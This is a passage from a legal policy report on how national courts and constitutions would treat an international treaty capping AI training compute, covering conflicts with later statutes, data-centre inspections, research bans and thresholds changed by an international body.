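Parliament could also weaken the agreement less openly, which would be harder to stop. A later act could define "training" to exclude reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that uses a growing share of developers' compute. The clause should defeat that definition, because the treaty's own way of counting training would still prevail, but somebody would have to go to court. Parliament could make that difficult by taking such cases away from the ordinary courts or by letting only a minister bring them. It could also cut the budget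 of the authority that reads the developers' logs. A judge would have no grounds to disapply that cut, because it wouldn't conflict with the wording of the training limits.

Parliament could also pardon a breach by passing an act that protected a laboratory's staff from punishment after the training run had finished. The state would keep the model. A court could disapply the pardon only if the priority clause also covered penalties. To extend the clause in this way, the drafters would need to protect the criminal provisions in the implementing statute as well as the training limits.

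## What a court does when a later law conflicts

Suppose a state has accepted a ban on training any AI model above 10^24 FLOP. Two years later, its parliament passes an act that licenses a national developer to train a model with up to 10^26 FLOP, and someone asks a court to stop the training run. Using 100,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would pass the ban's limit after about seven hours and reach the act's limit after about 29 days.

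The result depends on the country, but judges everywhere work through roughly the same questions:

1. Does the claimant have the right to bring the case?
2. Do the ban and the licence truly conflict, or could the developer obey both?
3. Can the judge read the licence so that it agrees with the ban (conforming interpretation)?
4. If not, can a court apply the ban as it stands (direct effect)?
5. Which of the two ranks higher or, if they rank equally, which came later?
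6. What can the judge order?

The developer wins if the claimant has no right to sue or the ban lacks direct effect. The claimant can win through interpretation alone, which judges often prefer because it does not require them to refuse to apply an act of parliament.

### Who may sue

A dangerous model would threaten everyone, which makes it hard for any one person to sue. US federal courts require claimants to show an injury that is concrete, imminent and their own. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that conservationists could not challenge American support for building projects abroad because they had no firm plans to visit the endangered animals there. A citizen who fears superintelligence probably could not sue either. A rival laboratory that had obeyed the ban and lost customers would have a better chance.

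German administrative courts normally hear only people who claim a breach of their own rights. British courts require a "sufficient interest", and in 1994 they let a campaign group challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia. EU law mostly leaves it to national rules to decide who can sue, as long as these don't make EU rights impossible to use in practice. In *Janecek* (2008) the European Court of Justice held that a man living beside a busy Munich road could demand an action plan once fine dust was at risk of exceeding the EU limit. A compute ceiling is also a numerical limit meant to protect the public, but breaching it doesn't endanger people in one place more than people elsewhere. No court has decided whether *Janecek* extends to it.

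The conflict could also reach a court even if no worried citizen sued. If the national AI authority ordered the developer to stop the run, the developer could sue and rely on its licence. A cloud company might also refuse to supply the chips because of the ban, and the developer might then sue it for breach of contract.

### Whether the ban and the licence truly conflict

The licence permits a large run but does not require one, so the developer could obey both rules by stopping at 10^24 FLOP. Under a narrow definition, two rules conflict only if nobody can obey both, while a wider definition also counts cases where one rule expressly permits what the other forbids. World Trade Organization panels used the wider definition in a 1997 dispute over bananas and the narrow one in a 1998 dispute over Indonesian cars.

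The claimant would argue for the narrow definition. The act might only meet a domestic licensing requirement and leave the ban in place, just as a driving licence does not exempt anyone from the speed limit. But parliament wrote 10^26 into the act, and her reading would leave the developer with 1 per cent of the compute that parliament granted. Few judges would believe that parliament meant this. Her argument would be much stronger if the act had only allowed the developer "to train models for climate research".

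### An EU member state

If the ban is in an EU regulation, the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Popławski* (2019) requires a national court first to interpret national law in line with EU law as far as possible. If the court cannot reconcile the two, it must disapply the national law, but only if the EU rule has direct effect.

The case concerned a man convicted in Poland and living in the Netherlands. Dutch law barred the Amsterdam court from sending him back but did not ensure that he would serve his sentence in the Netherlands. This conflicted with EU framework decisions, a type of act that had no direct effect under the express terms of the EU's treaties. The Amsterdam court asked whether primacy alone required it to disapply the Dutch law. The European Court of Justice said no, because otherwise the distinction between rules with direct effect and rules without it would disappear.

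A regulation providing that "no person may train" a model above 10^24 FLOP would have direct effect. A directive, which instructs member states to pass laws, would not be enough, because a court cannot use a directive by itself to impose a duty on a private company, even if its wording is exact. CEJE (2022), a centre for European legal studies in Geneva, describes a later case in which the judges applied *Popławski* to a dispute between private parties. The directive's provision was precise and unconditional, but the national court still had no duty under EU law to disapply the conflicting German decree. The cloud company that refused to supply chips could therefore rely on a regulation against the developer, but not on a directive.

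Some lawyers regret this restriction. *Direct Effect of EU Law and Disapplication of National Law*, a Spanish journal article, argues for the earlier approach, under which courts could also disapply a national law that exceeded the discretion an EU rule left to the state. For a ban that sets a fixed numerical limit, the two approaches lead to the same result.

The duty to disapply a later statute that conflicts with Community law comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Amministrazione delle Finanze dello Stato v Simmenthal S.p.A* (1978). Simmenthal had imported beef from France in 1973 and paid a fee for a health inspection at the border. An Italian judge found that the fee, which a 1970 statute had set, breached Community law. But Italy's Constitutional Court insisted that only it could remove a statute that conflicted with earlier Community rules.

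The European judges held that every national court must itself refuse to apply such a statute, without waiting for parliament to repeal it or for another court to strike it down. They objected even to a temporary delay, because the Community rule would not have its full effect in the meantime. By then Italy had abolished the fee and its Constitutional Court had declared the relevant provisions unconstitutional, but the European court still answered the question.

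A judge who disapplies the licence does not annul it, as the European Court of Justice made clear in a 1998 case about another Italian charge. So if the EU later raised its ceiling to 10^27 FLOP, the licence could take effect without a new vote in the national parliament. Government bodies have had the same duty to disapply since a 1989 judgment about a building contract in Milan, so a ministry should refuse to issue the licence.

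A final judgment would probably come too late to stop a 29-day run, so the claimant also needs an interim order. The European Court of Justice dealt with such orders in *The Queen v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame* (1990). The United Kingdom had passed an act in 1988 to stop foreign owners from using its fishing quotas. The act required at least 75 per cent British ownership, and 95 vessels owned or run by companies with mostly Spanish directors and shareholders could no longer fish from 1 April 1989 because they failed one or more of its conditions. The House of Lords accepted that without an interim order the owners would suffer irreparable harm even if they eventually won, but found that English law did not allow judges to suspend an act of Parliament or issue an interim injunction against the government. The European court told the Lords to set that rule aside. The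 Lords granted the order in July 1990, and a year later the European court held that the nationality conditions were unlawful.

The Lords had waited 13 months for that answer. The European Commission can also sue the member state directly. In the fishing dispute, it applied for an interim order on 4 August 1989 and obtained one 67 days later, on 10 October. The developer in the example would have finished training by then. But the court can act faster. In July 2017, it ordered Poland to suspend logging in the Białowieża forest a week after the Commission asked.

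The national judge would therefore have to disapply the licence and could stop the run while the case continued. The law on both points is settled, but any conclusion about whether a particular claimant may sue is an inference.

### Disputes over EU primacy

National constitutional courts accept this duty with reservations. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court says in *Protection of fundamental rights in individual cases is ensured* (2016) that it may review acts that EU law requires if this is indispensable to protect the country's constitutional identity. It used that power to overturn a decision to extradite a man whom an Italian court had convicted in his absence.

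The German court went further in May 2020, declaring that the European Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. It gave the bank three months to justify them. The bank supplied documents, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law.

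Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected parts of the doctrine that EU law takes precedence over national law in 2021. The European Commission sued, and in December 2025 the European Court of Justice held that Poland had breached its obligations. In a related dispute over the discipline of judges, the Commission deducted about 320 million euros in unpaid penalties from Poland's EU funds. Slovakia amended its constitution in September 2025 to put its own law first in matters of "national identity", and the Commission opened proceedings two months later.

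A French case from 2021 is the closest to a dispute about frontier AI. The European Court of Justice had restricted laws that made telecoms companies store data on all their customers, and the French government asked the Conseil d'État to declare that the court had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État refused and ordered changes to the French rules, but it allowed much of the storage to continue. It also reserved the right to set aside an EU rule that would leave a constitutional requirement such as national security without effective protection. A government that had licensed a model for its armed forces would make the same national security argument against a compute ceiling.

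None of these governments openly rejected EU law as a whole, and Germany and France avoided a final break. But each dispute lasted months or years, longer than the weeks a large training run takes.

### The United States

We now assume that the United States accepted the ban through a self-executing treaty or an implementing statute. Otherwise, under *Medellín*, the court would have no domestic ban to apply.

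American judges start with a rule from *Murray v. The Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804), in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that an act of Congress should never be read to violate the law of nations if any other possible reading remained. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had forbidden people living in the United States or under its protection to trade with French territory. An American warship seized the *Charming Betsy* as it sailed to the French island of Guadeloupe. Its owner, Jared Shattuck, had been born in Connecticut but had moved to a Danish island in his youth and become a Danish subject. Marshall held that Shattuck was not under American protection, so the act did not cover his ship.

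In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court applied a similar presumption to a treaty and a later statute. It held that the government could not collect the penalty it had imposed on the captain of a British liquor boat, because the treaty had removed its power to seize the boat where it did.

A federal court took the presumption furthest in *United States v. PLO* (1988). Congress had made it illegal for the Palestine Liberation Organization to keep an office in the United States, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The Justice Department sued to close the organisation's observer mission to the United Nations in New York. But a 1947 agreement with the UN required the United States to let people invited by the UN reach UN headquarters. Some of the act's supporters had said they wanted the mission closed, but the act mentioned neither the mission nor the agreement.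 Judge Edmund Palmieri held that Congress had not clearly chosen to breach the agreement and let the mission stay. The government did not appeal.

Ten years later the Supreme Court required much less from Congress before letting a statute override a treaty. Angel Breard, a citizen of Paraguay, was awaiting execution in Virginia for murder, and nobody had told him of his right to contact his consulate. He asked a federal court to hear evidence about this. In *Breard v. Greene* (1998) the justices refused to delay his execution, and Virginia carried it out the same evening. They refused partly because he had raised the point too late, and partly because a 1996 statute limited such hearings for prisoners who had not developed the facts of their claim in state court. The statute did not mention the consular treaty, but it prevailed because it was later and covered his case. The court also rejected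 Paraguay's own lawsuit against Virginia officials because the treaty did not clearly give a foreign country the right to sue in American courts.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile completely. The best explanation for the different outcomes is that the 1996 statute plainly applied to every prisoner in Breard's position, while Palmieri could plausibly read the 1987 act as excluding the UN mission. If the decisions do conflict, *Breard* carries more weight because the Supreme Court decided it, though in a hurry on the day of an execution.

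An act licensing a run of 10^26 FLOP cannot plausibly be read to keep the run below 10^24, so under settled law the judge would apply the last-in-time rule and let the developer train. If Congress had instead told a laboratory to build "the most capable model possible, notwithstanding any other law", *PLO* would support reading the order as subject to the ban. But this is an inference, and a judge who followed *Breard* closely might disagree.

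### The United Kingdom without a priority clause

A British court would reach the same result as an American court through simpler reasoning. If Parliament had never put the treaty into a statute, the judge would have no ban to apply. If Parliament had passed an ordinary implementing act, the later licensing act would repeal it wherever the two conflicted. Judges presume that Parliament does not mean to breach a treaty, but this presumption only helps when the wording is unclear. Under settled law the licence would prevail, unless a court accepted that the implementing act was a constitutional statute in the sense of *Thoburn*.

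### The United Kingdom with a priority clause

The best precedent for a priority clause is again *Factortame*, where the later law was a fishing act of 1988, passed 16 years after the European Communities Act. The House of Lords' *Regina v. Secretary of State for Transport, Ex parte Factortame Ltd* (1990) includes the opinion of Giuseppe Tesauro, the European court's Advocate General. He noted that the Lords already accepted a duty to prefer a clear Community rule to a conflicting statute, and were unsure only about suspending a statute before a conflict was established. Some critics saw an attack on Parliament's sovereignty. When the case returned to London, Lord Bridge replied that Parliament had accepted the limit voluntarily in 1972, when the primacy of Community law was already well established.

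The UK Supreme Court considered the present clause, section 7A of the 2018 Act, in *Allister* (2023). Jim Allister, a unionist politician in Northern Ireland, and others argued that the new trade rules for Northern Ireland breached the Acts of Union of 1800, which promised people in Ireland and Great Britain equal terms of trade. The court held that section 7A settled any conflict because it gives every other enactment effect subject to the withdrawal agreement. It therefore did not need to decide whether the Acts of Union were constitutional statutes. However, the Acts of Union came two centuries before section 7A, so *Allister* did not test the clause against a later act.

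*Dillon* (2026) concerned the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023, which offered immunity from prosecution to people who cooperated with a new commission, and ended inquests and civil claims over killings during the conflict. Martina Dillon, whose husband had been shot by loyalist gunmen in 1997, and three others challenged the act. They relied on Article 2 of the Windsor Framework, part of the withdrawal agreement, in which the United Kingdom promised that leaving the EU would not reduce certain rights in Northern Ireland. The High Court in Belfast disapplied several provisions under section 7A of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision on the immunity scheme. According to the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *Factsheet*, this was the first appeal the Supreme Court had heard against disapplying an act under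 Article 2.

Before the ruling, Frantziou and Deb (2025) pointed out in *Direct Effect, Disapplication and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* that the court would have to settle both whether the article has direct effect and whether it can lead judges to disapply an act. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of In the matter of an application by Martina Dillon* (2026), the article can have direct effect in some circumstances, if it contains a clear and precise obligation that needs no further action. The passages the applicants relied on, including references to "mutual respect" and "a right to remember", were too general. The EU directive on victims of crime did not help them either, because it dealt with individual prosecutions, not a national policy on immunity. The court found no breach, so it did not decide whether it would have had to disapply the act.

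Murray (2026), in *Hollowing out Northern Ireland’s Post-Brexit Rights Protections in Re Dillon*, criticises the ruling. On his reading, the withdrawal agreement requires the same remedies as EU law, including disapplication, and *Allister* confirms that section 7A implements this requirement. But the Law Society of Ireland's *Dillon ruling legal bulwark against rights diminution* reports that two scholars discussing the case agreed that it is unsettled whether section 7A requires judges to disapply a conflicting act automatically.

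The same case shows the usual British alternative, a declaration of incompatibility. The Belfast courts had declared parts of the 2023 Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and those declarations stand. As Richard Ekins explains in The Spectator, a law remains in force after such a declaration until the government or Parliament chooses to change it. A declaration would embarrass a government that had licensed a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but the developer could continue it. According to the New Law Journal, British judges will not disapply an act without clear statutory authority.

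The drafters of an AI act can supply that authority. Section 7A leaves the judge to infer the remedy, but the model priority clause for the training limits requires the court to disapply a conflicting licence and lets it stop the training run while the case is pending. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is also far more precise than "mutual respect". A British court would therefore probably disapply the licence, unless the licensing act expressly overrode the treaty. This is an inference from *Factortame* and *Allister*, because the Supreme Court has not applied a priority clause to a later act since the UK left the EU.

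### Germany

If Germany joined the agreement as an ordinary treaty and not through the EU, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) answers almost directly how a German court would treat a conflicting later statute. A married couple in Germany had declared the husband's Turkish salary tax-free under a 1985 treaty with Turkey. A 2003 German statute, which applied "irrespective of such treaty", allowed the exemption only with proof that he had paid tax in Turkey or that Turkey had waived it. The couple had no proof, so the tax office taxed the whole salary.

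The Federal Finance Court thought the 2003 statute unconstitutional because it broke Germany's treaty with Turkey. It could not set the statute aside itself and had to refer the question to the Constitutional Court, which took almost four years to rule.

Seven of the eight judges upheld the statute under the last-in-time rule. They reasoned that power in a democracy is temporary and that voters must be able to change the law by electing a new parliament. Only the executive can withdraw from a treaty, so a Bundestag that could not legislate against one would be bound by rules it no longer supported. The constitution's openness to international law requires judges to interpret statutes in line with treaties where they can, but does not let them ignore a statute's clear wording.

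Justice Doris König dissented. She thought the majority had given parliament a "carte blanche" to break treaties deliberately, and wanted courts to weigh democracy against the rule of law in each case. A judge would ask how important and urgent the new statute was, how it affected people who relied on the treaty, and whether Germany could have lawfully ended or changed its obligation. She would have struck the statute down because Germany could have withdrawn from the tax treaty in 2003 or 2004, and did so a few years later. Under her test, the licence for 10^26 FLOP would probably fail if the government could have withdrawn from the AI agreement within a reasonable time and parliament had not asked it to.

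The majority rejected her view, and it is settled law that a German court would let the developer train if the later act clearly permits the run. The outcome could differ under a vaguer act, because the majority also recognised that an earlier rule can prevail over a later one if it is more specific. A precise compute ceiling might prevail over a general act to promote research, but not over a licence for a named developer.

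Germany could get the opposite result by joining the agreement differently. The court noted that the constitution allows parliament to transfer powers to an international organisation and to give that organisation's rules priority over German statutes. If the agreement's technical body could set binding ceilings, parliament might use this power to give those ceilings priority. Nobody has tried this for AI, so it is uncertain whether the judges would accept it.

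### China

In China, the State Council or a ministry would probably issue the licence. If the Standing Committee had ratified the treaty, and the treaty ranked with statutes, as many scholars believe, it would outrank a ministry's licence. A court could in theory annul that licence. But the claimant would need a personal legal interest in it, and prosecutors can sue in the public interest only in listed fields such as environmental protection.

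If the Standing Committee passed a statute that included the licence, a court could not refuse to apply the statute. Chinese judges have little power to reject even lower-ranking rules. In 2003 Li Huijuan, a judge in Luoyang, wrote that a provincial rule on seed prices was invalid because it conflicted with a national statute. The provincial legislature protested, and her court moved to remove her from her post, though she later returned to work.

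Under China's Legislation Law, a later provision prevails over an earlier one from the same body. When a new general provision conflicts with an old special one and it is unclear which applies, the Standing Committee decides. In the example, the Standing Committee would then choose between the treaty and the licence it had passed itself.

China has a rule of conforming interpretation in only one field, trade cases against the government. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court instructed judges in these cases that when a law has several reasonable readings, they should choose the one that agrees with China's treaties. A judge might borrow this rule for AI, but the figure 10^26 has only one reasonable reading, so the licence would prevail. This is an inference, because no reported Chinese case appears to decide such a conflict.

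| System | Result in the example | Main authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member state, ban in a regulation | Court disapplies the licence | *Simmenthal*, *Factortame* | Settled law; standing is uncertain |
| United States | Licence prevails | *Whitney*, *Breard* | Settled law |
| United Kingdom, no priority clause | Licence prevails | *Ellen Street Estates* | Settled law |
| United Kingdom, priority clause | Court disapplies the licence, unless the licensing act expressly overrides the treaty | *Factortame*, *Allister* | Inference |
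| Germany, ordinary treaty | Licence prevails | Order of 15 December 2015 | Settled law |
| China, licence in a statute | Licence prevails | Legislation Law | Inference |

### What other states can do when the licence prevails

The state has still breached the treaty, even if its own courts let the developer train. As the Federal Constitutional Court explained in the tax case, the other parties can demand compliance and, failing that, reparation. If the breach is serious enough, they may also suspend or end the treaty.

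The wording of the ban determines when the other parties can object. If the treaty only forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, the breach begins about seven hours into the run. If each state has promised to "prohibit" such training, as in the MIRI draft, parliament breaches the treaty when the licence takes effect, and the other parties can object before training starts.

Under the general law of state responsibility, the state must first end the breach and then restore the earlier situation if it can. For a finished model, that would presumably mean deleting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. No tribunal has ordered this. Even after deletion, copies may exist, and researchers would remember what they learned from the training run. Money would be a poor substitute because the other parties would mainly have lost security.

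A state bringing a claim also needs a court or tribunal that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. An AI agreement would therefore have to provide for a court or arbitration. The 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States provided for arbitration, and in April 1988, during the dispute over the PLO's mission, the International Court advised that the United States had to arbitrate. Palmieri's ruling two months later made the arbitration unnecessary.

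States often settle for less than the law allows. Paraguay sued the United States over Breard in the International Court of Justice, but dropped the case in November 1998 after the American government apologised. Turkey took no specific steps over the German tax statute. In the United Kingdom, *Dillon* could cause a new dispute with the EU even though the British government won in its own court, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Dillon judgment and Withdrawal Agreement tensions*.

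A party to an AI agreement would have more at stake than Turkey did, and could pressure the developer directly. The licence has no force abroad, so other parties could ban the sale of the model in their own markets. They could also stop exporting chips to the state that issued the licence. If they had promised to supply those chips, they could justify stopping as a countermeasure, a breach that international law permits in response to an earlier breach. The countermeasure must be proportionate, and they must resume supply once the other state complies.

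## Constitutional limits on inspections, research bans and changed thresholds

A developer that loses under a priority clause can still claim that the agreement violates its constitutional rights, for example by letting foreign inspectors into its data centre. The clause does not block this claim, because nearly every country ranks its constitution above its treaties. The Netherlands, where some treaty provisions override the constitution, is a rare exception.

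Governments get their power to make treaties from their constitutions. If a treaty could override the US Constitution, the President and 67 senators could abolish jury trials through an agreement with one foreign country, without a constitutional amendment.

### When a treaty conflicts with the constitution

The leading American case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try such cases, and a court-martial without a jury sentenced her to life in prison. The Supreme Court allowed such trials in June 1956 but reheard the case and reversed itself a year later. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the President from the Constitution's limits. Only three other justices joined his opinion. Two more agreed with the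 result, but only for civilians tried for capital crimes in peacetime.

Black's statement has been the accepted view ever since. Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power* notes that the court has often placed the Constitution above treaties, but appears never to have held a treaty unconstitutional. In *Reid* the agreement with Britain stayed in force, and the court set aside only the statute on courts-martial. An American court that objected to part of an AI agreement would probably also set aside only the implementing statute, which would leave the United States in breach of the agreement.

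The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Kadi* (2008), where the obligation came from the UN Security Council. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without showing him the evidence. The court held that no international agreement could override the EU's basic constitutional principles, including the rights to a hearing and to judicial review. It annulled the EU regulation as it applied to Kadi, but kept the freeze in place for three months so the EU could correct its procedure. If an international AI body ordered a European company to stop its work, EU judges would likewise expect the company to be given reasons and a hearing.

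Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can review whether the EU still protects fundamental rights about as well as Germany does, whether an EU act respects the core of the German constitution, and whether the EU has stayed within the powers its members transferred to it. The court's 2020 ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases concerned the third question. The bank had bought more than 2 trillion euros of government bonds to raise inflation. Seven of the eight judges found that the bank had not shown how it had weighed this aim against the effects on savers, house prices and weak companies. They called the European Court of Justice's approval of the programme incomprehensible, and allowed the German central bank to keep participating only if a proper assessment was made.

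An international body that lowers a compute ceiling should therefore publish its reasons, including the costs it considered. Parliament also has to transfer the power to that body correctly. In February 2020 the German court annulled Germany's approval of a European patent court because the transfer of judicial power needed the votes of two thirds of all Bundestag members, and only about 35 members had voted.

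### Inspecting private data centres

The MIRI draft's continuous monitoring of chip clusters could include resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites. A state would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection, and accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government generally needs a warrant to inspect business premises if the owner objects. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. To get a warrant for a routine inspection, the government only has to show a judge that it chose the site under a neutral plan, even if it does not suspect a breach. The court exempts a few industries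 with a long history of close regulation, such as liquor and firearms, from the warrant requirement. In 2015 it counted only four such industries and refused to add hotels. Data centres would probably not qualify either, at least in an agreement's early years.

In 1998 the U.S. Congress wrote these rules into the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant once the government's sworn statement covers a fixed list of points. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

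The stricter standard would be a problem for AI inspections. A challenge inspection is meant to test a suspicion, which may come from a foreign intelligence service that won't reveal its source. An American judge might find the evidence too thin, or might need more than 24 hours to decide. Such warrants are also poorly suited to continuous monitoring, because each authorises one inspection with a start and an end.

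**Trade secrets and compensation.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as such property. The MIRI draft would require a developer to report all the code and data for any run above the monitoring threshold. The Coalition Technical Body would pass everything it received to the US and Chinese governments. If a Chinese competitor later used an American laboratory's training method, the laboratory could ask the US government for compensation.

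The 1998 Act provides for such claims. A company has to present initial evidence that an inspector took or disclosed its secrets, after which the United States has to disprove it. The government can try to recover what it pays from the inspector's home country, and the Act imposes sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector responsible. This would be harder to administer for AI, because the government would struggle to disprove a leak. A training method can fit in a few sentences that an inspector remembers, and a rival may have discovered the same method independently.

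Giving inspectors access to private property can require compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. A permanent camera in a data centre is a greater intrusion. But the court also said that the government may generally make safety inspections a condition of a licence.

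Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could compel owners to sell it their chips. At 2025 prices, the chips in a data centre with 10,000 H100s would cost over 300 million dollars. The draft avoids much of this expense by letting owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work in monitored facilities. By itself, a ban on large training runs would probably not require compensation. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling artefacts made with eagle feathers, even ones that traders had lawfully owned before the ban, because the traders could still keep and display them.

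**A national law can weaken inspections.** Some provisions of the 1998 Act go beyond what the Constitution requires. The President may refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security (22 U.S.C. § 6727). No sample collected by inspectors in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Inspectors may not see research data unless the Convention requires it. As passed, the Act also exempted from reporting and routine inspection any substance containing less than 80 per cent of a chemical on the Convention's third list.

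Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, written before the Act passed, argued that the power to refuse challenge inspections directly contradicts the American promise to accept them at any time and place. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that even supporters of the Convention feared other countries would copy these provisions and weaken it. The supporters had hoped to change the provisions in negotiations between the two houses, but Congress put the bill into a large budget act unamended. No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so the President's power to refuse one remains untested.

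Similar provisions could do more damage to an AI agreement. A President could refuse an inspection of the national laboratory that other governments suspected most, and China could do the same. Excluding research data could keep inspectors from the training code unless the treaty expressly gave them access. The MIRI draft handles samples better by putting a comparable restriction in the treaty itself. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility in any country, so no state gains an advantage by adding the rule at home.

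A treaty could require each state to have a national warrant procedure, with an on-call judge who can read secret evidence and must decide within, say, 12 hours. This would delay each contested inspection by up to 12 hours. Results would also be uneven, because an American judge could refuse a warrant while Chinese police can authorise their own searches.

States could instead license large data centres and make consent to inspection a condition of the licence. This would suit continuous monitoring and be faster, since inspectors would not need a new warrant for each visit. Courts might still strike down a condition that goes much further than safety requires. Congress was wary of a similar approach for chemicals, and the 1998 Act forbids the government to make anyone waive constitutional rights for the Convention's purposes in return for a federal contract or benefit. Licence conditions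 also give inspectors no right to enter unlicensed sites, where a secret training run is most likely.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection must allow the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on searches and property. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concerns in another way. An AI treaty should include this clause but no general national security exception. An American judge's refusal to allow a search would then not automatically put the United States in breach, though inspectors might have to settle for power records or interviews.

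### Bans on research and publication

Article VIII of the MIRI draft forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, and its examples include teaching and publishing. In the United States, teaching and publishing have far stronger constitutional protection than running a computation. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are most suspicious of orders that block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

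Supporters of a publication ban can cite *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and no statute had authorised an order against them. He also reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, a graver harm than wrongly restricting speech.

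An AI ministry could make the same argument about a paper that shows how to train a dangerous model on 16 chips. But the case is a weak precedent, because Warren was a trial judge issuing a temporary order and his reasoning does not bind other courts. Six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before the appeal court ruled, and the magazine published the article in November. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unresolved whether the Constitution allows the government to make private research secret from the moment it is created.

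The article also described a device that existing law already treated as secret. A ban on AI research would cover methods that thousands of people in universities and companies use for ordinary purposes. Many of them publish code, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A law professor had brought the case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website despite export controls.

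The government's best modern precedent is probably *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists wanted to teach two foreign groups on the US terrorist list how to use international law peacefully. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a statute that made this a crime, and gave weight to the government's judgement about national security. But the activists remained free to speak on their own. *Holder* would therefore support a ban on training the staff of a secret foreign AI project more strongly than a ban on publishing a paper.

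Banning the experiments raises fewer problems, because a compute ceiling regulates what people do with chips rather than what they say. A scientist might argue that the freedom to publish includes the freedom to experiment, but the Supreme Court has never held that it does.

Article 5 of Germany's constitution guarantees the freedom of science, including research, and parliament may limit it only to protect other constitutional values. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including for research, because they protected health, property and the environment. A research ban that parliament justified by the risk to human life would have a good chance of being upheld, provided it covered no more than was necessary.

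Negotiators could ban only experiments above a certain size and leave publication unrestricted. All parties could apply that rule uniformly, but useful ideas would still spread, and the size limit would have to fall faster to compensate. Or negotiators could require authors to submit papers on listed topics for review. Such a system would probably need the safeguards that the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) to survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. Under those safeguards, the authority must decide quickly, and if it wants to block publication, it must go to court and prove its case. A 30-day review would delay every paper on a listed topic, including harmless ones.

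Governments can also attach conditions to the research they fund, which avoids much of the constitutional difficulty but leaves out privately funded laboratories.

A treaty could also limit each state's duty to restrict publication to what its constitution allows. The United States insisted on a similar exception when it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, because the covenant requires states to prohibit war propaganda and some kinds of hate speech. With such an exception, China could ban AI papers that American researchers could still publish. Since anyone can read those papers online, the ban would in practice be only as strict as the constitution with the strongest protection for publication allows.

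### Thresholds changed by an international body

A fixed ceiling slowly loses its effect as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft responds with three procedures:

- The Coalition Technical Body can propose new thresholds, which either member of the initial Executive Council, the United States or China, can veto.
- If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can change the thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research at once. The change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it.
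- The council can amend the treaty itself by consensus, and the amendment takes effect without ratification by anyone.

Other parties may recommend amendments but cannot block them. Brazil could therefore be bound by a rule that only the United States and China had accepted. Many constitutions require a parliament to approve such new obligations. American courts would also have difficulties, even though the United States has a veto, because its representative on the council would be making law without Congress.

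The main American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, including up to 7,659 tonnes of new production, on conditions that included that each country should take its existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

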